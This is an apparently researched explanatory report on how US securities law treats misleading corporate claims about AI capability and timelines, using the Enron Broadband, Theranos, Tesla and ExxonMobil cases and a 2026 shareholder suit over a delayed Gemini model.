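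The reasonable investor in this test cares about returns, so a danger to the public is material only if it could cost the company money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this leaves out by comparing 1,901 incidents of harm involving AI with the risks that the companies responsible had described in their SEC filings. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or democratic processes.

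The 67% figure probably makes the companies' disclosure look better than it is, because a filing counted if it mentioned the right type of risk at all, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Allmendinger and colleagues report that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The SEC has declined to write special disclosure rules for AI and relies on materiality instead.

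### Opinions and vague praise

Much of what executives say about AI is opinion, such as "We believe that our models will automate most research by 2028," which cannot be true or false in the way that a benchmark score can. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when such statements are unlawful. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had said in an offering document that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers.

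Under *Omnicare*, a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a speaker lies by stating an opinion they do not hold, and an opinion can contain a false fact, as in "I believe our chips are the fastest because we alone use this design" when a competitor uses it too. A sincere opinion can also mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that contradict what investors would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees.

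Suppose Larkfield's chief executive says, "We believe the model will be ready by June." If the chief executive privately expects it to be ready in December, the statement is false. If the belief is sincere but nobody has asked the research team, or the whole team has said June is impossible, investors may have a case. Investors probably don't have a case if the head of research doubts the date but the head of engineering accepts it, because the Court said reasonable investors expect people to weigh conflicting facts when forming an opinion.

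*Omnicare* was about an offering document, but appeals courts have since applied it to claims under Rule 10b-5. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the appeals court in New York dismissed claims against a drug maker that had been optimistic about a new medicine without revealing the Food and Drug Administration's concerns about its trials. The court reasoned that sophisticated investors would expect a company and its regulator to argue about trials. An AI company could similarly argue that investors expect it to have disagreements with its researchers. But outsiders know less about how AI developers test models than about how drug trials work, so a court might be slower to assume that investors expected such disagreements.

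Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "Our safety research is world-class" would probably qualify, but "Our model scores higher than any competitor's on this test" would not, since anyone with the scores can check it. The defense is weaker when executives use vague words to hide specific facts they know. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), managers of a clothing retailer had said that its inventory was "in good shape" while allegedly knowing that much of it was nearly worthless. The federal appeals court in New York let the claim proceed.

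### The safe harbor for forecasts

Congress worried that companies would stop publishing forecasts if investors could sue whenever one turned out wrong. The 1995 act therefore created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, including plans, projections and the assumptions behind them. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case.

There are three ways for a company to qualify:

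- It labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautionary language, naming important factors that could make the result different. A speaker can do this aloud by referring listeners to a written document that contains the warnings.
- The statement is immaterial, which would defeat a claim anyway.
- The investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Recklessness is not enough here. For a statement by the company, the investors must prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge.

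The safe harbor does not cover descriptions of the present, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021) that a bare statement that a company is "on track" to meet a goal is forward-looking. Tesla had said in 2017 that it was on track to produce 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. Investors alleged that employees had told its chief executive, Elon Musk, that this was impossible. The court reasoned that any announced goal implies that the speaker thinks it achievable, so "on track" merely repeats the goal. A specific false claim about the state of the production line would have been outside the safe harbor. In California, where most large AI developers have their headquarters, "on track for June" is therefore much safer to say than "we finished training in March".

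The hardest case arises when a chief executive publishes adequate warnings alongside a forecast he or she doesn't believe. Congress put "or" between the safe harbor's conditions, so on a literal reading the warnings should be enough. The Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits have read the statute that way, holding that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant once the warnings are adequate. According to the congressional report on the bill, courts should not examine the speaker's state of mind in that situation. But in *Lormand v. US Unwired* (2009), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused the safe harbor to executives who had allegedly known their statements were misleading.

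Other courts have focused on whether the company's warnings were adequate. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the Seventh Circuit refused to dismiss a claim because the company might have left out the main risks it knew about. The appeals court in Washington, DC, held in *In re Harman International* (2015) that warnings aren't meaningful if they mislead about what has already happened. Under this approach, warning that "training runs may fail" does not protect Larkfield if a run has already failed.

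This makes the courts' disagreement less important than it looks. Executives who disbelieve their own forecast usually know something that makes them doubt it, and a warning that omits it may well be inadequate. The courts would differ most over an executive who disclosed every relevant fact but still gave a date he or she privately thought impossible.

Warnings can also mislead investors when the safe harbor doesn't apply. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over that warning. The Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal but dismissed it in late 2024 without a ruling, as it did in the Nvidia case.

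The safe harbor does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), or statements by companies that do not yet file reports with the SEC. Anthropic and SpaceX can therefore use it now that they are listed, but not for the forecasts in their IPO prospectuses. OpenAI cannot use it at all. An older doctrine called "bespeaks caution" may still protect both kinds of statement. Under it, courts read a forecast together with the specific warnings that accompany it.

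### Trading while the public does not know

A company that may lawfully stay silent can lose that freedom when it trades in its own shares. Insiders who know something material must either disclose it or refrain from trading in the company's shares. In the classic case, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a mining company drilled a remarkably rich test hole in Ontario in November 1963, and several insiders bought shares over the next few months. On April 12, 1964, the company issued a press release playing down rumors of a discovery, and four days later it announced a major one. The company had a legitimate reason to keep the find quiet while it bought up the surrounding land, but the insiders could not lawfully buy shares before the find was disclosed.

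Executives can reduce this problem by arranging sales in advance under Rule 10b5-1. Someone who has no inside information can adopt a plan that sets the terms of future trades, which can then go ahead whatever that person learns later. Since 2023, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade. If Larkfield's chief executive adopted a plan in March, the day after reading the 30% estimate, and the estimate was material, the plan would offer no protection.

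Courts apply the same duty to a company that buys back its own shares. Suppose Larkfield's directors learn, before the public does, that a new model works far better than expected. If Larkfield then buys shares from the public at the old price, it profits at the sellers' expense. It can be hard to judge whether an uncertain event is likely enough to be material. In 2018 Andeavor, an oil refiner, bought back $250 million of its shares shortly before its chief executive was due to resume merger talks with a larger company. Its lawyers had decided that the talks were too uncertain to be material. The SEC found that the lawyers had used an informal process and had not asked the chief executive how likely a deal was. Andeavor paid $20 million in 2020 to settle a charge of inadequate internal controls.

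Private companies face the duty to disclose most often when they buy shares from their staff. In *Finnerty v. Stiefel Laboratories* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict of about $1.5 million for a former employee of a family-owned skincare company. He had sold shares back to the company without knowing it was negotiating its own sale at a far higher price. An AI developer that wants to buy shares from departing engineers after a secret breakthrough would probably have to tell them about it first or delay the purchase.

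Many private developers instead arrange for employees to sell shares to outside investors. The buyers are then the ones at risk, because the employees may know about a failure that the buyers do not. The company isn't trading, but it often supplies the information the buyers rely on, and Rule 10b-5 covers any lie or half-truth in that information. Employees with material knowledge must also disclose it or refrain from selling, even though they may have promised the company to keep it confidential. In practice, the company has to give the buyers the information or postpone the sale.

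### Telling some investors first

Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which dates from 2000, restricts private briefings. If a listed company deliberately gives material non-public information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company normally has 24 hours to publish it, or until trading next opens if that is later.

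In 2022 AT&T paid $6.25 million, then the largest penalty of its kind, to settle a case under this rule. The SEC alleged that AT&T staff called analysts at about 20 firms in 2016 and shared internal figures on phone sales, so that the analysts would lower their forecasts and AT&T's results would not fall short of them.

The regulation forces listed companies closer to the single public statement in Farrell and Gibbons's model. Larkfield's chief executive could not tell fund managers "near" while telling the public nothing. But in the model, a speaker who would have been frank in private may then tell nobody.

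The regulation has large exceptions. It does not restrict what executives tell directors, and a company may brief investors who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so a developer can share its plans with a shareholder that also supplies its chips. The rule also does not cover conversations with journalists or ordinary business communications with customers. Private companies like OpenAI are not subject to it, so they can brief a favored investor in detail and tell another very little, provided neither account is misleading.

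### Stricter rules for a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must meet a higher standard. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it liable if its registration statement, the SEC filing that contains the prospectus, includes a false statement of material fact or a half-truth. The company is also liable if it leaves out a material fact that the rules required it to include, so Macquarie's silence might have made it liable under Section 11. Investors do not have to prove scienter or, in most cases, reliance.

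The company is liable even for an honest mistake. If Larkfield sold 100 million shares at $50, and the price then fell to $40, it could owe up to $1 billion unless it proved that something else caused some or all of the fall. Buyers must show that their shares came from the registered offering, which becomes difficult once other shares are trading.

Section 11 also gives directors a reason to compare the prospectus with what they know. Each director is personally liable, but has a defense if he or she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate. A director who had read that a training run failed would find it hard to use that defense if the prospectus described the run as a success.

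The law is less clear on how up to date a prospectus must be. Robinhood, an online brokerage, went public in July 2021. Investors allege that its offering documents hid a decline in trading after a craze for "meme stocks" and the cryptocurrency dogecoin faded. The company says it disclosed the risks extensively and warned of a downturn from the peaks in trading (Chung, 2026, *US Supreme Court to consider lawsuit over Robinhood's 2021 IPO*). A district judge dismissed the suit in 2024, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2025.

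The appeals courts disagree about when a company must disclose results from an unfinished quarter. The First Circuit has required disclosure only if the results are an "extreme departure" from earlier ones. The Ninth Circuit rejected that test in *Sodha v. Golubowski* (2025) and required Robinhood to disclose any material interim information. The 2–1 decision widened an existing split, as Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood IPO Ruling Widens Split, Beckoning to High Court* (2025) reported.

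Robinhood's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) argues that the Ninth Circuit dropped the requirement to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The opinion gives some support to the investors' narrower reading, that the case is about half-truths. In a passage quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Holds Companies May Need to Disclose Intra-Period Financial Results*, the court traced the duty to disclose to "the combination of a prior statement and a subsequent event".

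On November 13, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide the case, and Chung reports that a ruling is expected by the end of June. The Trump administration supports Robinhood. The dispute is about financial results, but the reasoning could extend to technology. If Larkfield's prospectus described steady progress up to June and a training run failed in August, investors who bought in October could use the Ninth Circuit's approach to argue that the failure made the earlier description misleading. Under the First Circuit's test, they would have to show that the failure was an extreme departure from what came before. Weeks or months pass between a company's last reported quarter and its offering, and AI developers can learn a lot in that time.

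### Changes in SEC policy since 2025

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants more companies to go public and is trying to reduce the burden on those that do. One proposal would let listed companies report results every six months instead of every quarter, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026). Groups representing investment professionals object that this would widen information gaps, as Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. Their concern is especially relevant to AI because a developer can release several models in six months. A company that chose the longer interval would also file fewer reports in which Item 303 required it to describe a known problem.

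Atkins would also welcome changes to the "gun-jumping" rules, which limit what a company can say while it is preparing to go public, according to Insurance Journal (2026). These rules give executives a legal reason to avoid discussing their technology in the months before an offering. Looser rules would let investors hear more, though a larger share of what they heard would be interviews and promotional material.

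In February 2026, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins discussed the long lists of risks in companies' filings. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) quotes the complaint that risk factors are "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". Companies list generic risks partly because warnings give them legal protection. Atkins suggested publishing common risks separately so that each company could refer to them. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026) describes another idea, which was to protect companies that fail to disclose the effects of widely publicized events affecting most companies. This would do little to protect a developer that hid its own failed training run, and shorter lists might make a specific warning easier to notice.

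The SEC also says it will choose its cases more selectively and concentrate on fraud that harms investors (Alston & Bird, 2026). It can still recover illegal profits without first identifying victims, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 2026 (Law360, *SEC Disgorgement Powers Stay Intact After High Court Fight*). But the SEC has withdrawn its policy against settling with defendants who later deny the allegations, so outsiders may now learn less from a settlement about what happened.

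The public may also learn less from private suits. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer hold up a company's public offering over bylaws that require shareholders to arbitrate securities claims. Arbitration is usually private. If AI developers adopted such bylaws, and state law allowed them, investors could still recover their losses, but the board papers supporting their claims would be less likely to become public.

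## When did companies' public and internal views of a technology diverge before?

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal documents, so they seldom learn whether its executives believed what they announced. In the four cases below, they found out months or years later. Enron's broadband division, the blood-testing company Theranos and the carmaker Tesla all made claims about a product that some of their own technical staff disputed. Critics accuse the oil company ExxonMobil, by contrast, of playing down a harm that its own scientists had forecast.

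### Enron Broadband's unfinished software

Enron, a Houston energy company, decided in 1998 to build an "intelligent" telecommunications network. Control software on every server would let customers buy exactly the capacity they needed, at the quality they chose. Enron also hoped to create a market for trading that capacity. In April 1999 it announced that the network was "Lit, Tested and Ready".

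On January 20, 2000, Enron presented the division to stock analysts as a core business. Joseph Hirko, the division's co-chief executive, told them that it had developed the software. Rex Shelby, a senior engineering executive, explained on video how the software was already controlling equipment in Enron's and its customers' networks. Enron's share price rose $13 that day, after rising nearly $20 in the run-up to the meeting, according to trial testimony reported in *Former Enron official says co-worker lied*.

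In its *First Amended Complaint* against seven former executives and employees, the SEC alleged that the division's software was still at the planning stage. Engineers were still exchanging emails about specifications and hoped to have the software running some time in 2001, according to the complaint. The network's intelligence had become a running joke, and key engineers were threatening to quit. At a planning meeting in December 1999, Hirko, Shelby and others allegedly discussed several functions that would not be ready until the middle of 2000.

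The SEC's evidence included drafts of the conference slides. Early drafts said the software was under development and would arrive later, in some cases as late as the third quarter of 2003. Successive edits removed all of these statements before the analysts saw the slides.

The case shows much less about Enron's directors. Jeffrey Skilling, who introduced the broadband division at the conference, was a director himself. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the board in 2002 criticized it mainly for tolerating risky accounting and conflicts of interest. The fraud charges concerned what executives told the market, so prosecutors did not have to show whether the outside directors believed in the software.

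The gap became public because Enron collapsed. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after its shares had fallen from more than $80 to less than $1 in under a year. A federal task force then examined the whole company, and the Department of Justice eventually announced a 218-count indictment against the seven broadband defendants. The SEC calculated that five of them had made about $155 million by selling Enron shares at inflated prices.

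Kenneth Rice, the division's other co-chief executive, pleaded guilty and testified against former colleagues in 2005. He told the jury that the software "did not exist", though as a cooperating witness he had a reason to help the prosecution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Broadband Case Ends in Deadlock*, much of the technical testimony was about what worked when, and whether the executives had described it to analysts in the present or the future tense. After a trial of about three months, the jury acquitted some defendants on some charges and deadlocked on most of the major ones. The Supreme Court held in *Yeager v. United States* (2009), a case involving one of the defendants, that such acquittals can prevent a retrial on related charges.

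Hirko pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2008 over a May 2000 press release, not the analyst conference. The release implied that the software was already working in the network, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Enron Broadband Co-Chief Executive Officer Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud* (2008). Hirko admitted approving the release with reckless indifference to the truth. He also admitted knowing that the software was under development the whole time he worked at Enron, and that Enron never installed it in the network. The plea agreement capped his prison term at 16 months, and he gave up about $8.7 million. Although prosecutors had the edited slides, they relied on guilty pleas to convict the division's executives over its technology.

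### Theranos's blood tests

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run fast, cheap tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The company began offering tests in Walgreens pharmacies in the fall of 2013 and sold shares privately to investors around the same time. Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, made many claims to those investors that trial evidence later contradicted. The table gives examples from the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2025).

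| What investors heard or believed | What the trial evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Theranos ran its tests only on its own devices | It developed 300 small-sample tests but ran only 12 on its own device, the Edison, and used other manufacturers' machines for the rest |
| The Department of Defense had brought in $200 million of revenue | Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 |
| Walgreens was expanding the partnership | Walgreens was cutting the number of stores that would offer the tests |
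| Drug companies had validated the technology | Holmes had put their logos on favorable reports without permission |

Laboratory staff knew that the Edison was unreliable. Before testing patients' blood, they checked the device's accuracy by running samples with known values, and it often failed. Erika Cheung, a junior laboratory associate, put the failure rate at about one in four. Staff told Holmes and Balwani about such problems as they arose, but the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device.

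Theranos also hid the problem during demonstrations. It put investors and other important visitors in a room with one of its devices, which appeared to be testing their blood. The device was running a program that tested nothing, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. Theranos needed the investors' money. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15 million in cash. It was spending up to $2 million a week, so it could have run out in less than eight weeks.

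Most of Theranos's directors had made their careers in government or the military. They included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and General James Mattis. Mattis testified at Elizabeth Holmes's trial that he had not known the company was relying on other companies' machines. Shultz's grandson Tyler, who had worked at Theranos, warned him, but Shultz believed Holmes.

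According to the journalist John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), Theranos directors decided in 2008 to replace Holmes as chief executive after learning of exaggerated revenue forecasts, but she talked them out of it. By the end of 2013, Holmes controlled nearly all the shareholder votes, so the later directors could not have removed her even if they had known more.

Former employees eventually bypassed the board. Tyler Shultz and others spoke to Carreyrou, who exposed the company in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2015, and Cheung complained to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Its inspectors arrived unannounced late that year and found failings that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos later voided every patient result from the Edison.

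In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three of them. It acquitted her of the charges involving patients and could not reach a verdict on the charges involving three other investors, who had bought shares in 2013. A second jury convicted Balwani on all counts, including those involving patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 11 years and 3 months in prison and Balwani to 12 years and 11 months, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

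On appeal, Holmes and Balwani argued that former employees had given expert opinions about the technology without meeting the legal standard for expert witnesses. The Ninth Circuit agreed in part. It found that a laboratory director gave an expert opinion by analyzing data and concluding that the Edison was unfit for use, but that Cheung, who had joined straight from college, could describe the failed checks as an ordinary witness. The court still upheld both convictions, because the directors would have qualified as experts and the other evidence was strong. The same objection to employees' testimony could arise in a trial over an AI model.

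The Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026).

### Tesla's self-driving dates

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly predicted when its cars would drive themselves. In 2016, he expected one to cross the United States without human help by the end of 2017. In 2019, he predicted more than a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. On an earnings call in January 2021, he said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year, Insurance Journal reported. At the end of each of those years, Tesla's customers still had to supervise their cars.

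Two months after that call, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Tesla about it in a March 9 conference call with CJ Moore, the company's director of Autopilot software. Miguel Acosta, who headed the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, summarized Moore's answer in a memo: "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), Musk had been predicting "Level 5" autonomy, meaning the car never needs a human driver. Moore placed Tesla at Level 2, which requires constant driver supervision.

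According to the memo, as reproduced in *Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ*, 824 vehicles were testing Tesla's city-driving feature at the time, 753 of them driven by employees, and they had covered about 153,000 miles. To reach the higher levels, a car would have to drive one or two million miles between driver interventions. The whole test fleet had driven less than a sixth of the shorter distance, so even if no driver had intervened, Tesla could not yet have shown that the software was good enough.

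But the memo is a regulator's summary of a call, and it does not prove that Musk was lying. Tesla's representatives said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and they could not tell the DMV whether that rate would be fast enough to reach Level 5 by the end of the year. People could have drawn different conclusions from the same data depending on how optimistic they were.

Neither the memo nor the later shareholder suit shows what Tesla's directors heard about the timeline. Musk is a director himself, and the others already had reason to watch what he announced. In 2018, after the SEC sued over his tweets about taking the company private, Tesla had agreed to set up a committee of independent directors to oversee his communications.

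The public learned of Moore's view within four months of the earnings call. Tesla had spoken frankly to a regulator subject to public records requests, and PlainSite, a legal transparency group, obtained the memo through such a request and published it in May 2021.

Investors sued Tesla and Musk in 2023 over statements made since 2019 about the safety, capability and timeline of Tesla's self-driving technology. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), the judge found that most of the statements were not false, were too vague to sue over, or qualified for the safe harbor for forecasts.

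The appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025. Eight of the challenged statements were about dates. In the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the judges classed at least four of them as opinions, and found nothing in the complaint to show that Musk did not honestly believe them. They gave several reasons why the DMV evidence did not help the investors:

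- Letters between Tesla and the DMV from late 2020 and March 2021 could not show that Musk's earlier statements had been false when he made them.
- Tesla never told the regulators that meeting the timeline was impossible.
- Its answers about city driving concerned a single feature of a larger system.

The investors also failed to show scienter, the intent or recklessness required for securities fraud. They argued that Musk was deeply involved in the engineering but could not identify anything specific he had learned that made his statements misleading. Former employees' accounts were too vague about what Musk knew and when. Tesla had repeatedly warned that the technology might take longer than planned. Musk sold many shares, but only after the bad news was out, and he needed the money to buy Twitter.

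This was a ruling on the investors' complaint, and no court has found Musk's dates reasonable. The judges designated it non-precedential, so other courts do not have to follow it. In January 2026, they refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

A newer investor suit accuses Tesla of overstating its success with self-driving technology. In April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

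Tesla's customers have also had trouble in court. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers had not proved that they all saw the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains. Investors in widely traded shares can usually rely on the market price instead of proving that they all saw the same statement.

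### ExxonMobil's climate forecasts

Exxon, and ExxonMobil after the 1999 merger with Mobil, spent years casting doubt on climate science in public. In 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran a newspaper advertisement headlined "Unsettled Science".

ExxonMobil's scientists had meanwhile been forecasting global warming since the 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared those forecasts with the temperatures that followed. They collected every available projection that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and published papers. Some came from the scientists' own models and others from outside research.

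Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. One test compared projected and actual warming over time. Another adjusted for differences between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels in the air. On average, the scientists projected warming of about 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C, which was close to what independent researchers had forecast.

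The study also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no change in temperature scores zero. Suppose the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a scientist had forecast 0.15°C. The forecast was wrong by 0.05°C, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by 0.20°C, so the score is

1 − 0.05/0.20 = 75%.

The warming projections in the company's records scored 72% on average. Its scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and correctly predicted when researchers would first detect human-caused warming. Rahmstorf and colleagues concluded that, by the 1980s, the company knew how much warming its products were likely to cause.

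The study is stronger evidence about the forecasts than about what anyone at the company believed. Nobody in 1985 could know that a projection would turn out to be accurate, and an executive could have sincerely considered it uncertain. The company didn't keep all of this secret either, since its scientists published some of their work in academic journals. But that work contradicted what the company told the general public. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's statement *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accused the company of exaggerating uncertainties and "feigning ignorance" about when warming would be measurable. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a longstanding critic of ExxonMobil, helped pay for the research, but other researchers can check the calculations against the documents.

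ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusion. It pointed to a 2019 New York judgment in which the judge praised the diligence of the company's staff.

Of the four companies, ExxonMobil left the clearest record of what its leaders were told. James Black, a senior scientist, briefed Exxon's management committee on the greenhouse effect in 1977. In 1989 Duane LeVine, a manager responsible for science and strategy, told the board that scientists generally expected significant warming by the middle of the 21st century. Both briefings appear in internal documents that journalists reported on in 2015. Supran and colleagues write that one of the memos discovered that year warned of "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050".

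In the New York case, the state accused ExxonMobil of telling investors that it used one set of assumptions about the future cost of carbon emissions while using another in its internal planning. The state did not have to prove intent, but it lost because it failed to show that the company had misled any reasonable investor about something material.

Most of the other suits come from states and local governments that want the company to pay for damage from climate change. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the oil company Suncor in 2018. The Supreme Court heard arguments in that case on October 5, 2026, and its ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar suits go ahead, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

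The oil companies argue that Boulder's lawsuit is an attempt to regulate emissions, which only federal law can do, while Boulder's lawyer told the US Supreme Court that the case is about deception. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several justices doubted the companies' broadest constitutional argument, but that in much of their questioning the justices treated the case as a dispute over pollution. Some also asked whether the court should be hearing the case so early. If the court decides it should not, Boulder can continue in the Colorado courts, which have not yet tried the question of deception.

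### Why did only two of the cases lead to convictions?

| Case | How the accounts differed | Main subject | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron Broadband | Investors heard that software worked when executives knew it was unfinished | Current capability | Guilty pleas, after a jury largely deadlocked |
| Theranos | Investors and directors did not hear about failures that executives knew of | Current capability and finances | Two executives convicted |
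| Tesla | Investors heard more confidence than the Autopilot software director had | Timeline | Main shareholder suit dismissed, a newer one filed |
| ExxonMobil | The public heard more doubt than the company's own forecasts supported | Forecast of harm | Company won in New York, local governments' suits unresolved |

The most important difference between these cases is whether the claims described what the technology already did or predicted what it would do. Hirko told analysts that Enron's division had developed the software, and Theranos led visitors to believe that its device was testing their blood. Both claims were false when they were made. Musk mostly predicted what Tesla would achieve, and courts are more lenient about forecasts. If Hirko had told the analysts that the software would be ready in 2001, prosecutors would have had a much harder case, which is why the argument over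 tenses at the Enron trial mattered.

Prosecutors and the SEC also had evidence of what individual executives knew. The SEC could show which meetings Hirko attended and which slides he received, and Holmes admitted adding the drug companies' logos. By contrast, the investors suing Tesla had a memo about what one of Musk's subordinates thought, written after most of the statements they challenged.

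Part of that difference comes from who brought the cases. Federal investigators could demand emails and offer plea deals to insiders like Rice. The Tesla investors lost before they could obtain internal documents, so nobody outside the company knows whether the documents would have helped their case. The dismissal is good evidence that courts protect optimistic forecasts, but we can't infer much from it about what Musk privately believed.

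Harm is harder to trace to ExxonMobil's statements than to those of Enron and Theranos, which took money from identifiable investors who could show what they had paid and lost. Someone whose house burns down in a wildfire has usually not bought ExxonMobil shares or relied on its advertisements. To win damages, a local government has to show that decades of statements increased fuel sales, that those sales increased emissions, and that the emissions caused local harm. Securities law is little help because it protects shareholders, who may even profit while the public remains unconcerned.

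The law is therefore likely to treat an AI developer more harshly for an exaggerated demonstration than for an exaggerated timeline. If Larkfield showed investors a model running a company's accounts unattended while employees secretly corrected its mistakes, it would be repeating what Theranos did. If it only predicted that the model would run the accounts unattended by June, its conduct would be closer to Tesla's. If it played down the danger of a model that can break into banks, the nearest comparison would be ExxonMobil, and the people harmed might wait a long time for a remedy.

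### The cases nobody can study

Researchers can only study divergences that have come to light, so these four cases are not a representative sample. Enron went bankrupt largely because of its accounting, and its slide drafts then became evidence. If the broadband division had finished its software in time and Enron had survived, investigators might never have read the drafts.

This makes it easy to misjudge how such claims usually end. Suppose 100 companies describe unfinished software as working, and 90 finish it before any customer notices. Investigators look closely at five of the 10 that fail. Anyone who studied only those five would conclude that the claim leads to disaster, although it didn't for 90 of the 100 companies. Executives who have seen colleagues get away with it may judge the odds more accurately than people who read court records.

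Enron's collapse gave economists a way to estimate how much fraud remains hidden. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, and Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to expose old misconduct. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared those clients with other companies in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The share could well be lower for claims about AI capability, since auditors check a company's accounts but not its benchmark scores.

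Court records contain far more about Enron's slides and Theranos's laboratory than about their board meetings, because investors who sue over a false statement do not have to show what the directors believed. Judges look closely at what directors knew mainly when shareholders sue the directors themselves, as Boeing's shareholders did after two 737 MAX crashes.

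## How have courts and regulators treated misleading claims about AI?

On October 2, 2026, a shareholder sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, over an AI model that Google had promised for June and still had not released. *Stewart v. Alphabet* comes closer than any earlier case to raising the question of whether a leading AI developer gave investors one timeline while its own researchers expected another. Many earlier cases concerned small companies that claimed to have automated work that people were still doing, and regulators have found those claims much easier to punish.

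### The Gemini model that never came out

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced Gemini 3.5 Pro on May 19 at I/O, Google's annual developer conference. In *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the edited transcript, he said that Google was already using the model internally, and that it was "showing great improvements" and would arrive the following month. According to Stewart, Pichai also told the audience, "Give us until next month to get it to you."

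Pichai repeated the June date while Alphabet was selling shares to raise about $85 billion for AI infrastructure. Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) includes his statement that "we expect Gemini 3.5 Pro will be coming in June". Stewart dates the remark to June 3, but the transcript suggests June 1, since it refers to "today's equity offering", which Alphabet announced that day.

Google had not released 3.5 Pro by the end of June. On July 16 Bloomberg reported that Google was "months behind schedule" and was trying to improve the model's coding. In late June, Google had changed the training data, but "the results were disappointing". The report drew on 10 current and former employees, according to Reuters reporter Babu. Alphabet's main class of shares closed 4.4% lower that day. On July 22 Pichai told analysts that the model was still in testing. On September 30 Google announced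 a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, and Reuters reported that the company no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro.

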